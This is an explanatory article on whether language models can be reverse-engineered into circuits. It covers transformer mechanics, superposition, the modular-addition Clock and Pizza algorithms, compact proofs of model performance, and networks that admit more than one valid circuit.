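# Whether Large Language Models Can Be Reverse-Engineered into Circuits

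## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training gradually changes these numbers to improve the network's outputs. Developers design the training but not the mechanisms it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand these mechanisms either.

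The field's most ambitious goal is modeled on reverse-engineering software. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into binary instructions for the machine, and someone who has only the binary can, with patience, work back to something readable. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed doing the same with transformers, the design behind almost all large language models. They hoped this would explain known safety problems and perhaps give warning of problems in models not yet built.

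The comparison with a binary is weaker than it looks because nobody wrote the trained network. A binary usually began as source code, with named variables and separate functions, because a person had to be able to write it. A readable version of a network may or may not exist, and the only way to find out is to try. Two of the groups that tried hardest have since changed their aims. Google DeepMind's group reported its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey (2026) reported Anthropic's in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

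### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A large language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a model's vocabulary may hold about 50,000 of them. To produce an answer, the surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token in the text. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to this vector, its value at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries, or dimensions, in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Attention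 layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 such pairs.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much the head draws on each position, and the values carry the information it moves. To score an earlier position, the head multiplies the current position's query by the earlier position's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one; scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head averages the value vectors with those weights, transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream at the current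 position.

MLP layers process each position separately. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a non-linear function to get its activation. The simplest function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero; many language models use smoother or more elaborate variants. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

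After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one contribution from each component that wrote to the stream (ignoring a rescaling step that most transformers include). Elhage and colleagues used this in 2021 to analyse the simplest transformers. A transformer with no layers can only use the current token, so the best it can learn is a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer, without MLPs, adds rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". For example, an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at".

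Researchers can also use the weights of such a model to predict a mistake. Because a head stores where to look separately from what to copy, a head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers found many errors of this type. They would look like noise to someone who saw only the model's outputs, but they follow directly from how the head stores its rules. This is a small example of what researchers hope to learn from reverse-engineering.

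### Features, circuits and a logic gate

The transformer work adopted an approach that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues developed in *Zoom In* (2020) by studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They based it on three claims, which they called speculative.

They first claim that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve, a floppy ear, or French text. It often corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of vectors formed by listing a layer's activations in order. Each direction is a fixed mixture of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron.

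"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" also claims that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can understand these too. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. These neurons take input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from detectors with a similar orientation are positive along the shape of the curve and slightly negative or zero around it, while the weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative.

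The last claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for this, mainly that curve detectors and one other low-level feature appeared in four image networks. They thought the research programme could continue if universality failed, but with much more work, because researchers would have to start again with each important model.

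*Zoom In* also describes circuits that carry out simple logic (AND, OR and XOR) over visual features. A small table can show the arithmetic for two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons that both give each input a weight of 1. Neuron A has a bias of 0, and neuron B has a bias of −1.

| x₁ | x₂ | A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | A − B | A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
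| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron B is an AND gate, active only when both inputs are. Neuron A is roughly an OR gate, active when either input is, but it outputs 2 instead of 1 when both are. A later neuron with weight 1 on A and −1 on B computes OR exactly. With weight −2 on B instead, it computes XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which no single ReLU neuron can compute from the original inputs. Anyone who has the weights and biases can work this out without running the network.

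The numbers 1, 1 and −1 determine B's arithmetic, but calling B an AND gate explains nothing until we know what x₁ and x₂ stand for. If they stand for wheels low in the picture and windows above them, B is a crude car detector, much like one that Olah and colleagues found. The AND label also holds only over a certain range of inputs. If x₁ can reach 2, B can output 1 even when x₂ is 0, so it is no longer an AND gate.

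### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This makes it harder to find out what the inputs stand for, which would be fairly easy if each neuron had one meaning. It also makes weights hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider individually.

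Their proposed explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. They had seen a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 whose signal seemed to spread in the next layer over neurons that mostly detected dogs. (Cammarata, one of the co-authors, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they misread these founding examples.) The geometry behind the idea is sound even if the examples were misread. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

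Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a case small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions. Point the three feature directions 120 degrees apart:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Storing a set of features means multiplying each direction by the strength of its feature and adding the results. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, and that overlap is the interference.

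If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the stored vector is (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the readout is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readout is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the correct features but at half their strength. If feature 1 is at strength 1 and feature 2 is at 0.5, the readout is 0.75, 0 and 0, so it misses feature 2 entirely. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the stored vector is (0, 0), the same as when no features are active, so no readout method can tell those two cases apart.

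So the scheme is worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about three inputs in ten thousand. The example also produces polysemantic neurons. If we treat the two coordinates as two neurons, the first neuron's value changes with all three features.

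In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that networks can learn such arrangements on their own during training. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can happen in a trained network, but not how much of it happens in a language model. The researchers wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

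Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues take two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and rotating back recovers each one perfectly. In the residual stream, one could rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to be meaningful. There is more reason to expect it of MLP neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately.

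A deeper difficulty is that researchers have no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three in the toy-model paper. "Any function of the input" includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "A concept that humans understand" excludes anything a network has discovered that people have not. They preferred "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", but admitted that this is slightly circular. Someone decompiling a program knows roughly what a variable is before starting, but researchers studying a neural network have to establish which units to use as part of the research. Two teams that chose different units could give different accounts of the same network.

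### Four senses of "understanding"

Even if researchers settled on the units of analysis, it would still be unclear when a network had been fully reverse-engineered. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues asked whether they fully understood their one-layer, attention-only model, and concluded that they understood it the way one understands a large database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but the table describing what a single head copies had about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

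In the most demanding sense, understanding a network means having a complete account of it, good enough to predict its output on any input. Sharkey and colleagues include this sense in their definition, which covers successful prediction "even on arbitrary inputs". They also count knowledge of the mechanisms that serves some practical goal, such as better control of the network, which is a much lower standard.

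A complete account of one behaviour is less demanding. It might explain how a network adds numbers on every input where it does so, but it doesn't cover anything else the network does. A trace of one prompt is narrower still. It shows which components led from a particular text to a particular output, and the network may use other components for a slightly different text. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction. They reserve the word "mechanistic" for research into how a model solves a general class of problems, whereas older interpretability research studied why a model made a particular decision.

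Detecting a single property is a different task. The researcher starts from a concept, such as "this text is in French", and trains a probe, a simple classifier that detects the property from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present, because a different kind of probe might recover it. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored at opposite ends of a single dimension. The best linear readout accounts for only half the variation in each feature, however sparse the features are, while a readout with a ReLU approaches all of it as they become rarer. Detection can be very useful even when the mechanism is unknown, as a dependable lie detector that worked on activations would be.

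These senses are easy to confuse, and a good trace or a good detector can be mistaken for a step towards the complete account. Four questions help to prevent this, whether the network has one layer or billions of parameters: over what range of inputs the explanation holds, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, what test it passed, and what it leaves unexplained.

The range of inputs an explanation covers matters most when the motive is safety, because an explanation that holds only on ordinary text may fail when it is needed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters (2026) returns to the aims of 2021 and argues that a theory shows its power by predicting new situations rather than explaining familiar ones. The writer calls for testing on patterns invented inside the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that trigger strange outputs,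 and malicious prompts.

A plausible story about what a neuron responds to is weak evidence, and intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. In an ablation, researchers remove a component or fix its output to see what the model does without it. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another to see its effect. Even a substitute that preserves the model's behaviour may compute it differently, so Shi and colleagues' scale of evidence ranks highest an account that correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

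The explanation of the curve detectors holds up fairly well under these questions. Olah and colleagues tested the detectors on photographs and on synthetic curves with many angles and curvatures. They then set all the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the original. They did not understand the role of many smaller weights, however, and some rare other stimulus might also activate the neurons. The curve detectors are also only one family of neurons in an early layer of an image network. Olah and colleagues granted that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole model, but supposed that with enough effort the larger claims would break down into smaller ones.

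## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known complete success in reverse-engineering a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 70 gives 7. They then worked out from the weights how the network did it.

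The input has three tokens (a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign), and the network gives its answer *c* at the equals sign. The network has one layer with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, so it had memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. By then the network must have had some general method, since the test pairs were not in the data it had memorised.

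### Addition as rotation

Picture a clock face with 113 hours instead of 12. To add *b* to *a*, start the hand at *a* and move it on by *b* hours; going past the top takes care of the remainder. The network does something like this on several faces at once. On the face with frequency *k*, each hour turns the hand by *k*/113 of a full circle, so the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, it carries out three steps:

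1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   - cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   - sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. The output weights compare that angle with every candidate answer *c*:
   - cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

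The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of the last expression over the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, and because 113 is prime, that happens only when *c* is the right answer.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, which the weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention can do some of this multiplication, since a head multiplies its attention weights by its value vectors and both can vary with the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that form such products, each at a single frequency. The other two heads just amplify the embeddings, and the MLP layer does the remaining multiplication.

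Take 50 + 70 at frequency 14. Fourteen times 50 is 700, which is six full turns and 22/113 of another, or about 70 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0.34 and 0.94. The number 70 lands at about 242 degrees, with cosine −0.47 and sine −0.88. Step 2 then gives

- cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = (0.34)(−0.47) − (0.94)(−0.88) = 0.67
- sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = (0.94)(−0.47) + (0.34)(−0.88) = −0.74

This is where 7 sits on the same face, at about 312 degrees, so candidate 7 scores 1 in step 3.

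Candidate 15 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 because it is eight hours away from 7, and eight hours at that frequency move the hand 112/113 of a turn, almost back to the start. The other frequencies distinguish 15 from 7 because the same eight hours move the hand to a different position at each of them. The table shows the scores for the right answer and two wrong candidates, weighting all five frequencies equally for simplicity.

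| Candidate *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59, so the margin has grown from about 0.002 to 2.41. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so with frequency 14 alone, the network would have to magnify its outputs thousands of times to be confident. Training included weight decay, which penalises the large weights this would require.

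### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues looked for this structure with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. An arbitrary table of 113 entries would need waves at all 56 possible frequencies. The embedding had significant components at only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits reduced to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of the total size. The formulas in step 2 explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along those directions, and the formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

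The description could fit the network well by coincidence, so the researchers also intervened in the network's computation and measured the effect on the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. It is zero for a perfect network and 4.73 for one that guesses evenly among the 113 possible answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
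| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. This is strong evidence that the network relies on these five frequencies and very little else. Somewhat surprisingly, the loss fell when the researchers removed everything except the five. The other components were evidently hurting performance, but leaving them out means that the formulas describe a simpler network than the one training produced. The remaining 79 neurons fitted a single-frequency formula less well.

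The explanation also accounted for the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues computed two measures on copies of the network saved throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies kept. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with only those five removed, so it rises once the network stops depending on memory. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which showed that the circuit was forming even though performance on the unseen pairs hardly moved. The jump came only in the last stage, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

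Researchers must already know the finished algorithm to use these measures, and they couldn't have used them to predict when the jump would come. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still names grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

Four more networks with different random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Nanda and colleagues found variants of the algorithm in every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised, including some with two layers and some with other prime numbers. But the fit was sometimes much looser. In one network, trained on 80% of the pairs, the step 3 formula explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron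 and the initial weights determine which one wins.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that a slightly different network solves the same problem in another way. They named the earlier algorithm the Clock. Their variant had constant attention, meaning that every head always gave every token the same weight. Such a head can add the embeddings of *a* and *b* but can't multiply them. The network still reached 100% accuracy, adding modulo 59.

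What it does, they argued, is take the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × ( cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2) )

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to find out which line it is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices. Half the angle has to become the whole angle, and absolute values are enough for that, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. ReLU neurons can produce absolute values easily, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The resulting logits are the Clock's multiplied by an extra factor:

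|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

That factor is a weakness because the signal almost vanishes when *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is near the centre. For the numbers 50 and 70 in the example above, at 70 and 242 degrees, the factor is 0.07. Using several circles reduces the problem, since pairs that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%; with three it was 91.4%, and with six 100%.

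The extra factor also distinguishes the two algorithms. The logit for the right answer depended strongly on *a* − *b* in the constant-attention network but not in the ordinary transformer. When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from the Pizza to the Clock as attention increased. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher level of attention.

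Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks in these experiments and about one in ten of the deeper ones had circular embeddings. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. So a complete explanation of one network may not apply to another, even when both do the same task perfectly.

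Researchers now dispute how different the two algorithms are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the inputs to each group as a whole. A Clock should produce a ring at this point, because it has already added the angles. Both networks produced a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

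*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. In the table of scores above, for example, frequency 14 alone narrows the answer to 7, 15, 23 and other numbers about eight apart, and each further frequency rules out some of them.

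The disagreement is over step 2, and partly over how much detail two algorithms must share to count as the same. It does not extend to the circular embeddings, the few frequencies or the final sum of cosines. Researchers have had a similar disagreement about networks that compose the elements of mathematical groups.

### Measuring an explanation by what it can prove

Because careful researchers can disagree about the middle of so small a network, a stricter test of completeness would be useful. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed using an explanation of a network to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input always proves an exact bound, but this proof is as long as possible and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least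 0% requires no computation.

A good explanation should allow something in between, by showing that the model handles many inputs the same way, so that one check covers them all. The proof must assume the worst possible behavior for anything the explanation doesn't cover. The measure therefore has two parts, the length of the proof (the computation needed to check it) and the tightness of the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this measure has the advantage of testing an explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

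Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers that have no MLPs and pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies using different amounts of this explanation. Three of them show the trade-off. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of free parameters that the explanation leaves open.

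| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses under five percentage points. The third reduces computation by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, as one would want from such a measure.

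The measure also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for bounding sums, the third proof guarantees only 34.9%, even though the number of unexplained dimensions is the same. A loose bound may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or that it is good but nobody has yet found a good proof based on it.

Gross and colleagues ran into a more serious obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. In these networks, the matrix that governs attention is dominated by one pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so a proof can replace the matrix with that pattern and lose very little. But the matrix is a product of several smaller ones. To save more computation, the proof has to simplify each of those separately and then assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than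 the actual error, so the proof guarantees nothing. The errors mostly don't build up in the real network, but the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for this. If so, the problem should get worse with more layers, and even a correct explanation of a deep network might support only weak guarantees.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to re-examine modular addition and exposed a gap in earlier work. Researchers had described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed that the layer turned one into the other only by running it on every input. By the standard of compact proofs, that counts as no understanding of the MLP.

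Yip and colleagues filled the gap for constant-attention networks. Each neuron has its own offset *φ* around the circle, and its output weights use almost exactly twice that offset. The offsets are spread fairly evenly, so adding up the neurons' contributions is like adding the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, which is the usual way to approximate an integral. The integral in question has an exact value:

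∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), with *φ* running from −π to π

The layer computes this to within 3% to 5%. A proof that avoids running the model on every input could only guarantee an error below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound under 100% is informative, but most of the layer's precision remains unproved. The researchers attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel.

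They also found that the logits of their supposed Pizza network, taken as a whole, fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, which the Pizza account had missed. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Each neuron carries a weak second wave at twice its main frequency, which strengthens the signal where the Pizza formula's extra factor is close to zero.

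So far, people have had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a procedure that could in principle replace this manual work. The procedure starts from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to represent activations from many layers as a single set of features. When tested on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, it gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

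Much of the error in these bounds arises because several features feed the same neuron, and the proof tracks only the strongest, which on average supplied 30% of the total. Retraining the crosscoder to concentrate its features raised that share to 80%, but it then reconstructed the activations about 20% less accurately.

### Why modular addition was tractable

Several properties of the task made the success possible. The right answer is always known, so the researchers could compare the network with the function it was supposed to compute. Addition modulo 113 is also equivalent to rotation around a circle, and a Fourier transform is the natural tool for finding rotations, so they could describe large tables of weights with a few waves. Nobody has a comparable formula for predicting the next word of a news article. The network also did only this task, whereas Claude uses the same weights to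 add two-digit numbers as it does for everything else. Even so, Nanda and colleagues reported that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and thought larger models would need automated methods.

The tiny input space may have mattered most. There were only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check every claim on all of them, with no unusual inputs left untested. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token prompts, far too many to check exhaustively. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could still run every input.

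## Small networks with more than one correct circuit

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza may mean that someone made a mistake. More awkwardly, two different explanations of one network may both pass every test that researchers normally apply. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single it out. If circuits are not identifiable, speaking of "the circuit" behind a behaviour is misleading, however carefully researchers look for it.

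### Several circuits for XOR

This can happen in a network small enough to check by hand. The earlier XOR circuit computes A − 2B, where A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). We can add two neurons, P = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and Q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and have the network answer "yes" when A − 2B + P + Q is at least 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | A − 2B | P + Q | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
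| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The network still gets every input right if we remove P and Q, or if we remove A and B instead. But the two pairs use different algorithms. A and B compute "at least one input is on, but not both", while P and Q compute "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Neither pair works if it loses a neuron, so we can't choose between them by preferring smaller circuits. If we count larger circuits too, six of the 15 possible combinations of neurons get every input right.

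Méloux, Maniu and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained tiny networks made only of MLP layers on logic functions such as XOR. The small size let them check every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one, and they did this for both of the strategies that researchers use on larger models.

The "where-then-what" strategy locates a circuit first and then interprets it. The researchers kept every part of the network that computed XOR without error on its own, then counted the ways to read each one as a diagram of logic gates. The reading depends on which activations count as "on". Neuron A, for example, outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on XOR's four possible inputs, so it is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5. In one small XOR network, 85 circuits computed XOR without error,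 with an average of about 536 valid readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

"What-then-where" starts from an algorithm and looks for the neurons, or directions in activation space, that hold its intermediate values. The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for "at least one input is on". The researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but pastes in the candidate neurons' activations from a run on (1, 0). With only that variable switched on, the algorithm would output "yes", so the network should too if those neurons hold the variable. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could score 100% on the same network, and that a single algorithm could score 100% at several places in the network.

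More varied interventions can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. In the hand-made network, forcing P to 1 on the input (0, 0) raises the total to 1 and changes the answer to "yes". This would not happen if A and B were the whole circuit, so the best account is that the network contains both mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly proves that, in an even simpler network with two redundant pathways, testing each circuit in isolation cannot distinguish them, but intervening on single components can. In a large model, though, a backup pathway may act only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that would expose it is an open problem. Until that problem is solved, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

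Méloux and colleagues also asked whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough, even if others would do as well. This is reasonable when the competing explanations make the same predictions. For XOR, researchers can test all four inputs, so any circuits they accept must give the same outputs. In a language model, two circuits may give the same outputs on every prompt tested so far but different outputs on a new one.

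### Two accounts of networks that compose permutations

Researchers faced a choice between explanations of networks trained on a task related to modular addition. The numbers modulo 113 form a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer to combine these rearrangements and explained it with representation theory, which represents group elements as matrices.

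A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices of *a* and *b* gives the matrix of their combination *ab*. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them using its ReLU neurons, and compares the product with every candidate answer *c* by adding up the diagonal entries of the matrix for *abc*⁻¹. The modular addition algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

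In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the representation that contributed most scores a candidate *c* by counting the objects that *c* and the right answer send to the same place, then subtracting one. The right answer scores 4, and a candidate with just two objects swapped scores 2. The network also used a representation that scores +1 if an even number of swaps separates *c* from the right answer and −1 if an odd number does, so it counts against candidates that are one swap away. Together, the two scores explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Other networks used different representations, so the researchers concluded that the general algorithm is universal but the particular circuits are not.

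Stander and colleagues studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and described a different algorithm. They noticed that one neuron's inputs took nearly the same value on all the permutations in a coset, then found the same pattern in almost every neuron. Cosets divide a group into classes of equal size, and one such class is the 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 3. In their account, a neuron stays near zero if the answer belongs to its class. Otherwise it can fire, and its output weights then lower the scores of every answer in the class. The network combines many neurons to rule out all but one permutation.

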